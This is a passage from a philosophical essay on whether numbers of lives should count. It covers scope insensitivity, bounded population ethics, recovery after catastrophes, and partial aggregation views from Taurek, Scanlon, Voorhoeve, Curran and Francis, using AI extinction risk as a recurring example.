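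Dickert, Västfjäll and two colleagues write this down in *Scope Insensitivity: The Limits of Intuitive Valuation of Human Lives in Public Policy* (2015), which is not the Yudkowsky essay of the same name. The exponent is 1 until the number of people at risk reaches a threshold at which the group might not survive, and more than 1 after that. (Taken literally, this makes the value jump. With a threshold of 8 billion and an exponent of 1.1 beyond it, one more person at risk would make the threat almost ten times as serious. The extra weight should presumably apply only to lives beyond the threshold.)

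The position of the threshold matters. If 10,000 people could rebuild the human population, a war that left 82 million survivors would leave humanity far above the threshold, and all the extra badness would fall within Parfit's last step. The value of the group's survival also can't replace the value of its members. Dickert and colleagues mention that if the goal is to save just enough people for a group to survive, the value of saving lives might rise steeply up to that number and then level off or even drop. A rescuer with only that goal could stop after saving 10,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people.

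### Would it matter how many Egyptians there were?

Philosophers have their own reasons for thinking that extra people add less and less value. Population ethics deals with how the number of people affects the value of an outcome. On the simplest theory, we add up everyone's wellbeing, so that a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living is better than one with ten billion people who live wonderfully. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the 1980s the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng worked out theories on which an additional life adds less when there are already many others. One version of such a theory is:

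value = A × f(N)

Here A is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, N is how many of them there are, and f grows more and more slowly. It may also be bounded. For example, let

f(N) = K × N / (K + N)

with K equal to a trillion. This is close to N when there are only a few billion people, but it never reaches a trillion, however many people there are. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each then have a value of about 990 billion. If everyone's wellbeing were 0.1, no number of people could bring the value up to even 100 billion. Simple addition would prefer the second world once it had more than ten trillion people.

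This concerns how many people ever live, so it doesn't by itself justify ignoring the number of early deaths. A child who dies at six has still lived, and her death lowers the average. The early death of each of her classmates would lower it by the same amount if each lost an equally good life. So if the deaths don't change who is born later, a theory of this form makes a thousand early deaths a thousand times as bad as one.

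We could instead apply the diminishing curve to the number of people alive at a given moment, as the table does. But with 8.2 billion people alive, the curve is almost straight over the range of any ordinary rescue. If value is the square root of the number alive, saving 200,000 people is worth 100.0006 times as much as saving 2,000. Alexandrie and Eden, following Tarsney and Thomas, similarly note that such theories have practically the same implications as simple addition when there are enough other people whom our choices don't affect. Neither theory gives us a reason to offer the same sum to save 2,000 lives as to save 200,000.

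The standard objection is that these theories make the value of a rescue depend on people unconnected to it. In the example with K, saving someone is worth her gain in wellbeing multiplied by K / (K + N). If N is 100 billion, that factor is 0.91. If historians discovered that a great many more ancient Egyptians had lived, or astronomers found distant inhabited planets, and N rose to 200 billion, the factor would fall to 0.83. Pulling a child out of a river would then be worth 8 per cent less.

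One reply is to count only the people our choice affects, which leaves out the Egyptians. But then the value depends on how we divide up our choices. If value is the square root of the number saved, saving 100 people in 100 separate rescues has a value of 100, while saving them all in one rescue has a value of 10. This is the same add-up problem as in the surveys, and a better theory of value shouldn't have it.

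A more promising reply is that the number of ancient Egyptians changes nothing that matters to a rescuer. A larger number lowers the value of every rescue by the same proportion, so it never makes saving two people better than saving three. It does affect how saving people compares with creating more of them, since the value of an extra life falls faster than the value of a rescue as N grows. That may be less strange, because a couple on an almost empty planet arguably have a reason to have children that a couple in a crowded world lack. But most of us would think this reason depends on how many people are alive at the time, not on how many lived in ancient Egypt.

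### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Parfit's case that the last step is the greater loss relies on demography as well as ethics. If 1 per cent survive and their descendants eventually fill the world again, the first step kills 8.1 billion people and delays later generations, while the last step prevents everyone who would have lived afterwards. But if the population never recovers, a war that leaves 1 per cent alive also prevents 99 per cent of those later lives. The last step then accounts for only 1 per cent of the total loss, even if every generation counts equally.

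Alexandrie and Eden, whose working paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, examine this assumption. They grant that future people count fully and ask how a small donor who cares about all generations should choose between risks. They suppose that governments care only about people now alive, and have already spread their spending so that an extra dollar on any risk does those people equal good. The value of the donor's dollar is then proportional to a ratio:

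share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction scores 1, because it takes 100 per cent of both. A disaster from which the population soon recovers scores close to 0. If a war kills half the population and the population stays at half of what it would have been, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, which is also 1. Preventing that war is then as good a use of the donor's money as preventing extinction.

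Whether a population recovers from a disaster depends on why people have children. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, so people grow richer and have larger families until the population reaches its limit again. In the second model, social norms decide family size. Survivors have as many children as they would have had without the disaster, so the population stays proportionally smaller until the norms change.

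The third, the Barro–Becker model, is the one economists mostly use for modern fertility. Survivors have more capital each and earn higher wages, so they can afford more children but lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. With standard figures, Alexandrie and Eden find that a disaster that kills more than about 13 per cent of people reduces the long-run population by an even larger share. The long-run loss is largest relative to the share killed when a disaster kills roughly 35 per cent. They warn readers to rely on this result only to show that preventing a smaller disaster could do more good per dollar than preventing extinction.

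They are more confident that, in economic models of this kind, parents respond to their own wages and wealth, not to how many other people there are. If a nuclear war kills half the people and destroys half the factories, each survivor has as much capital as before, so families stay the same size and the population stays halved. In the Malthusian model, where land limits the population, permanently destroying farmland would also keep the population lower.

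To show what this could mean, Alexandrie and Eden imagine a charity that provides bed nets against malaria, at $5,000 per life saved, and $40,000 of capital for each person saved, which is about the world average per person. If the population stayed larger by the same proportion for ever, and 10^24 people would otherwise live in future, $100 would add about 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times a published estimate of the lives gained by spending the same money on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden don't think anyone should take the figure literally. It mostly shows that multiplying any permanent change by 10^24 gives an enormous number.

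The crux is whether population eventually reaches a ceiling. If 82 million survivors' descendants increased by 0.1 per cent a year, there would be 8.2 billion of them after about 4,600 years. If there is a ceiling, they would reach it about that much later than a population that had avoided the war, which is a short delay out of a billion years. Without a ceiling, the population that had avoided the war would keep growing at the same rate, and the survivors' descendants would never catch up. Alexandrie and Eden give reasons to expect population to reach a ceiling, including evolution in favour of people who want large families, and machine labour that grows until it runs out of energy or land. Against this, birth rates in many rich and middle-income countries are already too low to replace the population. But Parfit's argument doesn't need a full recovery, and Alexandrie and Eden themselves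 summarise it as relying on a partial one.

An AI catastrophe could be harder to recover from than a nuclear war, because the war would end, while an AI system that had killed 99 per cent of humanity might still be running and might prevent the survivors from rebuilding. For someone who cares mainly about later generations, this would make the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone much smaller. It also gives the AI Impacts surveys some justification for combining extinction with permanent disempowerment.

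### What happens to the 8.2 million

In the test case, a policy lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8.2 million living people in expectation. The policy is worth more than 8.2 million ordinary lives if each additional living person adds less value than the last. If value is the square root of the number of people alive, for example, everyone dying is twice as bad as 8.2 billion ordinary deaths, meaning deaths in a world where almost everybody else survives. The policy is then worth 16.4 million ordinary lives. Slovic's line that bends upwards near extinction also makes the policy worth more than 8.2 million lives, by an amount that depends on how sharply the line bends.

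A bound can instead apply only to the value of future people. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that at least 10^16 people could live in future, which is more than a million for each person alive today. Suppose we value the living in full but the future at no more than a trillion lives. The future is then worth about 120 times as much as the present population, instead of a million times as much. The 8.2 million does not change, because it counts only people now alive. People also use bounds of this kind to resist offers of huge rewards at tiny probabilities.

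Only the curve over deaths makes the loss of the living count for less. With an exponent of 0.32, the death of all 8.2 billion people is about 1,500 times as bad as a single death, and the policy is worth one and a half lives. A year's deaths on American roads, which Jenni and Loewenstein put at 50,000, would be more than 30 times as bad as human extinction if each happened in a separate crash. Treating the year's road deaths as one disaster would avoid this result, because together they would be 32 times as bad as one death, far less bad than extinction. But one could then ask why the disaster should cover a year rather than a day or a century, and why it should stop at the American border.

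## One man's agony or a football match for millions

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagines that a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful shocks. To free him, rescuers must take the station off the air for fifteen minutes, but it is showing a World Cup match that won't finish for another hour. Waiting wouldn't make his injury worse, but he would spend the hour in agony. Scanlon argues that the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching.

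Many philosophers agree that the number of viewers is irrelevant. No viewer stands to lose more than fifteen minutes of football, and nobody could decently ask Jones to endure an hour of agony for that. Adding sixty million viewers doesn't make any one viewer's loss bigger. This claim is stronger than saying that each additional loss counts for a little less than the last. If the total kept growing without limit, however slowly, a large enough audience would still outweigh Jones. Not everyone shares the intuition. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post written during that year's tournament, suspects that some Harvard philosophers would help Jones immediately but doubts that most people would.

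Under full aggregation, we should choose the option with the best total of gains and losses. Suppose that a death counts as 100, a headache as 0.01, and missing fifteen minutes of a match as a tenth of a headache, or 0.001. This year's World Cup final had 62.8 million American viewers (Axios, *World Cup final draws record 62.8M U.S. viewers*, 2026). If they all missed fifteen minutes, their losses would total 62,800, as much as 628 deaths. On these figures, we should keep the match on even if the shocks were going to kill Jones.

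A full aggregator can say that missing some football is much less bad than that. But if Jones's hour of agony counts as 5, each viewer's loss must be below about eight millionths of a headache for the sum to favour him, and a larger audience would lower that limit. It seems more honest for a full aggregator to admit that enough viewers would outweigh him.

### Taurek's coin

At the other extreme, Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, denies that we can add up different people's losses. He imagines a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, though most people think it obvious that we should save the five. He accepts that we may save the five and denies only that we have to (*Do Numbers Count?*, Pomona College course notes, 2021).

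"Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek writes, because many people's minor headaches don't add up to anybody's migraine. Similarly, each of the five stands to lose one life, as does the sixth. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, traces this to a doubt about value. Saving Larry is better for Larry and saving Mary is better for Mary, but Taurek doesn't believe that an outcome can be better without being better *for* someone. Tossing a coin gives all six the same chance, which Taurek thinks is the right way to show equal concern for them.

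One can accept that nobody suffers five deaths and still think five deaths are worse than one. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) puts the objection as a question: why should the losses of the additional people count for nothing? The philosopher John Sanders considers a choice between saving one person and saving ten billion, where Taurek's argument would still give each side a fifty-fifty chance.

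Scanlon and the philosopher Frances Kamm try to show that Taurek is wrong without adding up people's claims. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out their argument with three patients. If Alan and Bob both need a medicine and there is enough for only one of them, we may save either. Now suppose Christine needs it too, and there is enough for Bob and Christine together or for Alan alone. If we may still save either side, Christine's life seems to have made no difference, which is unfair to her. Kamm and Scanlon conclude that Bob's claim balances Alan's, and that Christine's claim then breaks the tie.

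Doggett replies on Taurek's behalf that Christine does make a difference. Because she is there, we may save her, just as we may save Bob because he is there, and if we save Bob we must save her too. Anyone who insists that her presence must oblige us to save the pair is assuming what Kamm and Scanlon set out to prove. Doggett is probably right that their argument can't force Taurek to give in. But on Taurek's view, the difference Christine makes matters only once we have decided to help Bob, so adding a million people to their side would give us no more reason to choose it.

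As a compromise, Jens Timmermann suggests a lottery in which every person's life adds to their side's chances. Bob and Christine would then have a two-in-three chance of being saved, and a group of 200,000 would have a 99 per cent chance against a group of 2,000. Scanlon objects that once we have given full weight to the reason for saving each person, there is nothing left for a lottery to settle.

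In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka tries to show that a view like Taurek's is irrational. His target is a "numbers skeptic" who accepts much of common sense. She agrees that we must save Alan and Bob rather than Alan alone if we can, because that is better for Bob and worse for nobody, and that if one person faces death and another faces paralysis, we should prevent the death. She denies only that we must save two people rather than one other person.

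Otsuka first asks whether the sceptic can consistently treat the two kinds of rescue differently. Suppose that a drug can save any one of three people, Alan, Bob and Christine, and that mixing it with a herb would let it save any two. The sceptic agrees that we must then save two, since we could save someone else along with whoever we were going to save. But if Bob and Christine turn out to be the only possible pair, she says that we may save Alan alone. This looks odd, because when we must do one of several things and only one remains possible, we must normally do that one. Otsuka nevertheless accepts her explanation that saving Alan alone was wrong only because we could have saved someone else along with him, which we no longer can.

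His second example is more damaging. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and the sceptic has three pills. One pill would restore the use of both arms to any of the first three patients, but extra pills would not help them further. The fourth patient would regain the use of one limb for each pill he took.

| Pills for the first three patients | Pills for the fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|
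| One each | None | Three people regain both arms |
| One each for two of them | One | Two people regain both arms, the fourth regains one arm |
| One for one of them | Two | One person regains both arms, and so does the fourth |
| None | Three | The fourth regains both arms and a leg |

The sceptic prefers each row to the one below it, because moving down a row takes two limbs from one person to give one limb to another. But she also prefers the last row to the first, because the last gives the fourth patient three limbs, while the first gives each of the others only two. So whichever row she chooses, she prefers another. Someone who counts limbs can rank the rows consistently from first to last, because they restore six, five, four and three.

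She could avoid this problem by refusing to compare one person's harm with another's. Otsuka notes that Taurek may never have accepted such comparisons. But Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that without them we wouldn't have to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another's minor pain. We would then have no duty to free Jones even if only one person were watching the match. Parfit thinks people may put their own welfare ahead of a stranger's greater need, but that a rescuer with nothing at stake can't use that permission on their behalf.

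In some cases, numbers don't seem to settle what a rescuer must do. Tenenbaum describes a woman, Sam, who is wading out to save a drowning baby. The baby has just smiled at her when a lifeguard rings to say that two other babies are drowning in the next pond. It seems permissible for Sam to go on, although she should have gone to the other pond if she had known about it from the start. Tenenbaum thinks the difference is that she has already set out to save this particular child. That wouldn't help someone who is still deciding which appeal to support.

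### Which claims to add up

Anybody who wants to rescue Jones whatever the audience, and also to save five people rather than one, has to add up some losses and ignore others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a rule for doing so, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. He restates it for health care, in five parts, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015):

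1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy all of them.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. We should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, weighting each by its strength.

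Suppose that "strong enough" means at least a fifth as strong. If a death counts as 100, a claim is relevant to it if it counts as at least 20. The loss of a limb counts as 30, so three lost limbs (90) do not outweigh a death but four (120) do. A headache counts as 0.01, so no number of headaches outweighs a death, whereas on full aggregation 10,001 would. If Jones's agony counts as 5, a viewer's loss is relevant to it only if it counts as at least 1, which is as bad as a hundred headaches. Missing some of a match isn't nearly that bad, so the viewers' losses are not relevant, however many viewers there are.

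Voorhoeve bases a claim's relevance on how far people may favour their own interests. Someone about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to prevent it, even if he could use them to save a stranger from a fatal illness, though saving the stranger would be admirable. If he were only about to have a headache, he would have to save the stranger. Voorhoeve asks us to imagine ourselves in each person's place and favour that person's interests as much as morality permits. If we could then want their claim to come before the strongest competing one, he says we can sympathise with it and should count it.

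This can be written as a formula. If people may weigh their own wellbeing at most M times as heavily as a stranger's, someone with a claim of strength w may put it ahead of a stranger's claim of strength s when

M × w ≥ s

which is the same as w / s ≥ 1 / M. A relevance threshold of one fifth therefore corresponds to letting people count themselves up to five times. A woman could then save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, because 5 × 30 is 150, but not her own finger if it counts for 6.

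Like Taurek, Voorhoeve starts from what people may do for themselves, but he doesn't infer that a rescuer may do the same for them. The rescuer uses these permissions only to decide which claims to count, and then adds up those claims impartially. The idea is attractive because if each person with a headache would have to give way to the dying man in a choice between the two of them, none can complain individually when we save him. But one of them might reply, "I would give way if I were the only one, but there are a million of us." Voorhoeve has to hold that a group can't demand something just because it is large, if no member could demand it alone.

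Voorhoeve thinks one-to-one comparisons are only part of morality and deserve some respect alongside adding up. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* also objects that his argument relies on one interpretation of such comparisons without acknowledging others. John Halstead complains that the rule is ad hoc, adjusted until it gives the answers Voorhoeve wants. Voorhoeve replies that confident judgments about cases are part of the evidence for a moral principle, and that his principle also explains them.

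Some evidence suggests that others share those judgments. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents judged whether preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving a young adult's life, and whether preventing enough headaches should. About 64 per cent said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as his rule requires. Another 31 per cent said no to both, and only 4 per cent said yes to both. He warns that the sample probably overrepresented people interested in the question.

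### From a death to 50,000 headaches

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that for any serious harm there is a slightly milder one, and that it seems worse for enough people to suffer the milder harm than for one person to suffer the serious one. If we repeat this step often enough, we get from death down to headaches. Voorhoeve's rule allows such steps, as the following table shows with a threshold of one fifth.

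| Harm | How bad for each person | People | Total | Size compared with the harm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 100 | 1 | 100 | |
| Loss of a limb | 30 | 4 | 120 | 30% |
| Loss of a finger | 6 | 30 | 180 | 20% |
| Broken toe | 1.2 | 200 | 240 | 20% |
| Week of flu | 0.24 | 1,250 | 300 | 20% |
| Heavy cold | 0.05 | 8,000 | 400 | 21% |
| Headache | 0.01 | 50,000 | 500 | 20% |

In a choice between any two neighbouring rows, we should prevent the harms in the lower one. If "worse than" is transitive, as "taller than" is, then 50,000 headaches are worse than a death. Voorhoeve can't reject any single step, so he has to deny that the steps together imply this conclusion.

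The first three rows alone produce a circle. His rule favours 30 fingers over four limbs, and four limbs over one life. But it favours the life over the fingers, because a finger is irrelevant to a death. Unlike Otsuka's sceptic, someone who follows the rule can still act when all three options are open. The death makes the fingers irrelevant, so she saves the limbs.

But then whether she saves the limbs or the fingers depends on whether she *could* have saved a life, even though she won't save it in either case. Norcross, Parfit and Halstead find this perplexing. She would have to spend time finding out whether she could save the dying person, only to leave him to die. And it is strange to think that she shows respect for his life by saving somebody else's arm.

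Voorhoeve answers with a case about a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker for a few months because you would rather live alone. Then an acquaintance whom you once promised a room asks to stay. You may not break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. Since you now have to share your home anyway, you would rather do more good, so you take in the asylum seeker. The acquaintance's request has changed what you should do, even though you turn him down. So if you thought he might have emailed to ask for the room, you should check.

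This shows that an option can matter even when nobody takes it. It is less convincing as a parallel, because breaking a promise for no good reason wrongs the person it was made to, and it is unclear whether the dying man is similarly wronged when we save 30 fingers instead of four limbs. He dies in either case, and the people who lose their fingers could fairly ask what good their loss did him. Privitera (2017) concludes in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems that cyclic choices create. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Patrick Tomlin praises the rule's clarity but argues that it also breaks plausible rules of consistency. Mann defends the rule in *The relevance view*.

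The threshold also creates a sudden jump. If it is exactly a fifth, six people who would each suffer a harm of 20 outweigh a death, while a million who would each suffer a harm of 19.9 count for nothing. Alec Walen suggests a smoother version in which a claim gradually loses weight as it weakens relative to the strongest one, and reaches zero at the threshold. That removes the jump, but we still have to say where the threshold is. Voorhoeve's appeal to self-concern at least gives a reason for putting it in one place rather than another. Nobody can say exactly how great a loss a person must accept to save a stranger's life, but few people doubt that one must accept a headache and needn't accept paraplegia.

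Daniel Hausman objects that health services routinely treat minor ailments with money that could save lives. Voorhoeve replies that a few untreated colds turn into dangerous infections, and that people may pay more into a system that also treats their small complaints, in which case treating them doesn't reduce the money available for saving lives. When minor treatments do compete directly with lives, people can object strongly. In 1990, officials in Oregon caused a public outcry by recommending, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, that the state's health programme for poor people rank capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis. Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the people who would die. That doesn't really count against Voorhoeve, since his rule relies on sympathy with the person who has most to lose.

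### Two thousand deaths and two hundred thousand

Partial aggregation can therefore defend one kind of insensitivity to numbers, which is ignoring how many people suffer a small harm when somebody else faces a much greater one. The objections about cycles are serious, but full aggregation implies that enough football viewers outweigh Jones, which many people will find harder to believe.

It doesn't justify treating 2,000 deaths like 200,000. Each death is equally bad for the person who dies, so every claim is relevant to every other, and the totals on the scale are 200,000 and 20 million. The same goes for birds in oil ponds, if birds have claims at all, because a bird's death is no milder when more birds die with it. It also doesn't justify favouring the smaller refugee camp, since 4,500 lives add up to the same total in either camp.

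Only Taurek's view treats the two death tolls alike, and it only partly fits people's judgments. When Fetherstonhaugh's students ranked medical treatments side by side, most of them put the one that saved the most lives first rather than leaving the choice to a coin toss. Taurek also denies that there is any total to compare, so he wouldn't say that 2,000 deaths are as bad as 200,000. Someone who offers about $80 to save either number of birds isn't committed to such a radical claim.

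Partial aggregation can also require too much when the small harms are financial. A tax of $100 on every American household would raise about $13 billion. If no household's loss of $100 is relevant to a death, the rule requires the tax even if it would save only one person. Defenders of the rule can reply that the government could use the same money to save thousands of other people, whose claims are just as strong. They can also point out that a thousand such taxes would cost each household $100,000, which may well be relevant. But if the money had no better use and there was only one tax, they would have to accept it, just as they accept that any number of viewers must miss the match.

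### Everyone on the same side

Suppose AI would certainly kill everyone within ten years unless governments delayed it, and a delay would certainly prevent this but cost each person $1,000. The delay would kill nobody. Everyone who pays would otherwise die, so the delay is better for each person considered separately, and Taurek's argument gives no reason to flip a coin. He can support saving 8.2 billion people without adding up their lives.

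The number of people wouldn't affect how much each should be willing to pay. Someone in a doomed village of 2,000 has the same reason to give up $1,000 for her life as someone in a doomed city of 200,000. If each person paid that, the village would spend $2 million and the city $200 million, so the total is proportional to the number of lives even though nobody has counted them. Taurek's view gives no more reason to rescue the city than the village only if outsiders are paying, and there are no outsiders when everyone faces extinction.

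This agreement is fragile, however. Suppose a woman with cancer will die this year if the delay goes ahead, but without it an AI-designed drug would keep her alive until the catastrophe. The delay would shorten her life by almost ten years. On full or partial aggregation, the billions of people who would gain decades easily outweigh her. But on Taurek's view their number doesn't count against her, so this one patient is enough to remove the duty to save everyone else.

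## Ten patients or research on AI safety

The delay in that last example would certainly save billions of people, each with decades of life at stake. Real policies on AI only improve people's odds of survival. The policy in the extinction test case has a 99.9 per cent chance of making no difference, and someone might prefer to spend the money on patients whom a hospital can almost certainly save, even though there are far fewer of them. The philosopher Emma Curran has an argument for this preference that doesn't rely on overlooking the numbers.

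Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and the research would halve that risk. The number of lives it saves in expectation is:

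100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50

That is 40 more than the treatment saves, but each citizen's risk of death falls by only one in two million. Curran argues that if there are limits on adding up different people's claims, Arthur must treat the patients.

Her target is longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future because so many people may live in it. She assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same claims as we do. She thinks most attempts to help them resemble Arthur's research, because we can't control the far future well enough to improve any one person's prospects by much. But everyone in Arthur's country is already alive, so the example is also relevant to the extinction test case.

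### Ex ante and ex post claims

When a harm may never happen, we can assess the strength of a person's claim in two ways. Ex ante, we identify each person by name and ask how much an act would improve their prospects. Ex post, we identify people by what happens to them in the possible outcomes, for example as "the person who would die without the vaccine", even if nobody can yet say who that is.

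Curran illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease unless each gets a dose as a vaccine. Ex ante, Bernard faces near-certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk, so Bernard has by far the strongest claim. Ex post, one person dies whichever option we choose, so Bernard's claim is equal to that of the person who would fall ill. If there were only a 60 per cent chance that one of the five would fall ill, Curran would discount that person's ex post claim by 40 per cent.

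In Arthur's case, if a death counts as 100, as in the last section, each patient's ex ante claim counts as almost 100 and each citizen's as 0.00005, a two-hundredth as much as a headache. Someone who compares claims one pair at a time will treat the patients. So will someone who follows Voorhoeve's rule, unless such tiny claims are relevant to a claim to be saved from near-certain death.

The research looks better ex post if the citizens' risks are independent. About 100 of them would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could tell the ten patients that he is letting them die because he expects to save about 50 others.

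But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or none of them, so 50 deaths is not a possible outcome. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result. So Curran thinks we should count 100 million separate claims against death, each discounted by 99.99995 per cent. She thinks adding them up would be like adding up the inconvenience to a trainload of passengers to justify running over a man on the track. In her view, the expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen, which it fails to be in this case.

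### Harry and the choking child

Curran also proposes a Sacrifice Test for whether a claim is relevant, based on Voorhoeve's idea that people may favour their own interests only up to a point. We imagine that someone could save another person from the larger harm by accepting the smaller harm themselves. If they would be morally required to do so, a claim to be spared the smaller harm is irrelevant to a claim to be spared the larger one.

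Curran applies the test to a case in which a man called Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a dangerous road. Nobody else is around to help. Harry can't see any cars, but there is a very small risk that one will appear and kill him as he crosses. Most people think he must cross. She infers that a claim to be spared a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to a claim to be spared a large one.

This looks right for a risk of one in two million. Americans suffer roughly one fatal injury per ten million car journeys, so the risk is about that of five journeys, which anyone should be willing to make to save a child.

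But Harry's risk falls on him alone. Suppose his only route to the child runs through a laboratory, and going in would create a one-in-two-million chance of releasing a virus that would kill 100 million people. Each of them would face the same small risk that Harry faces on the road, but it is far from obvious that he should go in. Curran could reply that Harry would be causing the deaths, whereas Arthur would only be failing to prevent them. That difference is real, but the example still suggests that we can't learn how to treat a risk shared by 100 million people just by asking what one of them should accept.

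### What Curran changed

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a few changes. She drops Bernard and rewords the Sacrifice Test, which originally compared a harm with a "greater harm". That was awkward because Harry and the child both risk the same harm, death. She also says that she is discussing only our reasons to help others, so people may still have selfish reasons to reduce a risk that threatens them too.

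More importantly, she answers two objections. One is that Arthur's case is unusual because the initial risk is so small, while some real catastrophes are much more likely. Curran replies that the size of the *reduction* determines how strong people's claims are. A person whose risk falls from 10 per cent to 9.99995 per cent gains no more than one of Arthur's citizens does. She allows two exceptions. Some acts, such as leaving money in trust, may affect the future with high probability. And people who face a large risk are worse off to begin with, which might give their claims extra weight.

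The other objection concerns the order of Curran's steps. She discounts each claim for its improbability and then asks whether it is relevant. If we asked about relevance first, the citizens' claims against death would be relevant to the patients' claims. We could then add them up, discount the total, and get the equivalent of 50 deaths against the patients' ten. Curran dealt with this in a footnote in 2022 but now replies in full. Suppose that a new flight path would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. If we judged relevance before discounting for improbability, his claim against death would make the travellers' claims to convenience irrelevant, and nobody could use the route.

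Curran leaves open whether we should accept her conclusion about Arthur or treat it as a reason to give up the limits on adding up claims. She still thinks a plausible theory should forbid running over the man on the track and permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

### Eight million New Yorkers and a hundred Texans

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) tries to show that a partial aggregator can do both. In his main example, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. We can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which saves 800 people in expectation, or save the Texans. He notes that the usual ex ante and ex post versions of partial aggregation both imply that we should save the Texans.

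Francis starts with a case where the deaths are certain. A lottery will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or a Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so the standard ex ante view implies that their claims are irrelevant and we should save Ted. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong. In a more extreme version, the view implies that we should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion people whom a lottery will pick from a distant population of a quintillion.

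The philosopher Bastian Steuwer disagrees and thinks saving Ted is defensible if the lottery is truly random. He argues, in part, that choosing the 800 leads to circular preferences when combined with other plausible claims. Francis replies that partial aggregation has this problem even without risk, as the cases of the limbs and fingers showed. Johann Frick, another philosopher, accepts that we should save the 800 but attributes this to a separate reason to make people better off. Francis objects that this reason would have to let deaths add up without also letting enough headaches outweigh a death. Explaining how would require the very theory of partial aggregation under risk that we were looking for.

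Francis argues that if the New Yorkers' claims are relevant in the lottery, they must also be relevant when the city faces a single catastrophe, because each New Yorker has the same one-in-10,000 risk of death in both cases. A theory that compares people one at a time shouldn't make the relevance of a person's claim depend on how many others share the risk, or on whether they would all die together. So even a small risk of death is relevant when weighed against certain death. By the same argument, Arthur's 100 million citizens have relevant claims, and he should fund the research.

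Someone who assesses claims ex post can resist this argument, since she can count 800 strong claims in the lottery and only heavily discounted ones in the catastrophe. Francis therefore argues against that approach separately. In Francis's example, 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can either cancel the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. There is a 99 per cent chance that somebody will die, so on the ex post view the broken fingers are irrelevant, just as they would be if Ted held all 99 million tickets.

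Now suppose that Bill is the only person who has to enter, with one ticket. We may obviously heal the fingers and let him run a one-in-100-million risk. People drive to hospital with broken fingers, although this puts pedestrians in some danger. Yet Bill's risk is the same as it was when 99 million people held tickets. The ex post theorist has to say that other people's tickets made the broken fingers irrelevant, even though no individual has more at stake.

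Otsuka suggests that the person who will die has a strong claim, even though we can't say who that is. Francis asks whether Bill would still have this claim if his ticket were the winning one and nobody else had entered. If so, we could never let anyone run such a risk without first knowing the outcome. If not, the strength of his claim depends on the other entrants.

This is the main disagreement between Curran and Francis. Curran cares about what Arthur can honestly tell the patients he expects, which depends on whether the citizens would die together, whereas Francis cares about what each person stands to lose, which is the same either way. Someone who limits aggregation *because* people are separate individuals will find it hard to reject Francis's principle. She could instead limit it simply because she thinks Jones matters more than a football match, but then she would need a different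 explanation of why the viewers' losses shouldn't be added together.

### Three kinds of strength

If a small risk of death is relevant to certain death, we need to explain why the islander's small risk doesn't stop us from using the new flight path. Francis answers that a claim can be strong in one way and weak in another. Its aggregative strength is how much it adds to the total once we have decided to count it. Its relevance-retaining strength is its ability to stay relevant beside a stronger claim, and its irrelevance-making strength is its ability to exclude a weaker one.

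On his view, the probability of the harm reduces how much a claim adds to the total and how easily it excludes others, but not its capacity to stay relevant. That depends only on how badly the person could be harmed if things went wrong. Francis calls this the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance view. These are the figures for Arthur's choice, treating the patients' deaths as certain:

| | Each patient | Each citizen |
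|---|---|---|
| Aggregative strength | 100 | 0.00005 |
| Relevance-retaining strength | 100 | 100 |
| Irrelevance-making strength | 100 | 0.00005 |
| Number of people | 10 | 100 million |
| Total to add up | 1,000 | 5,000 |

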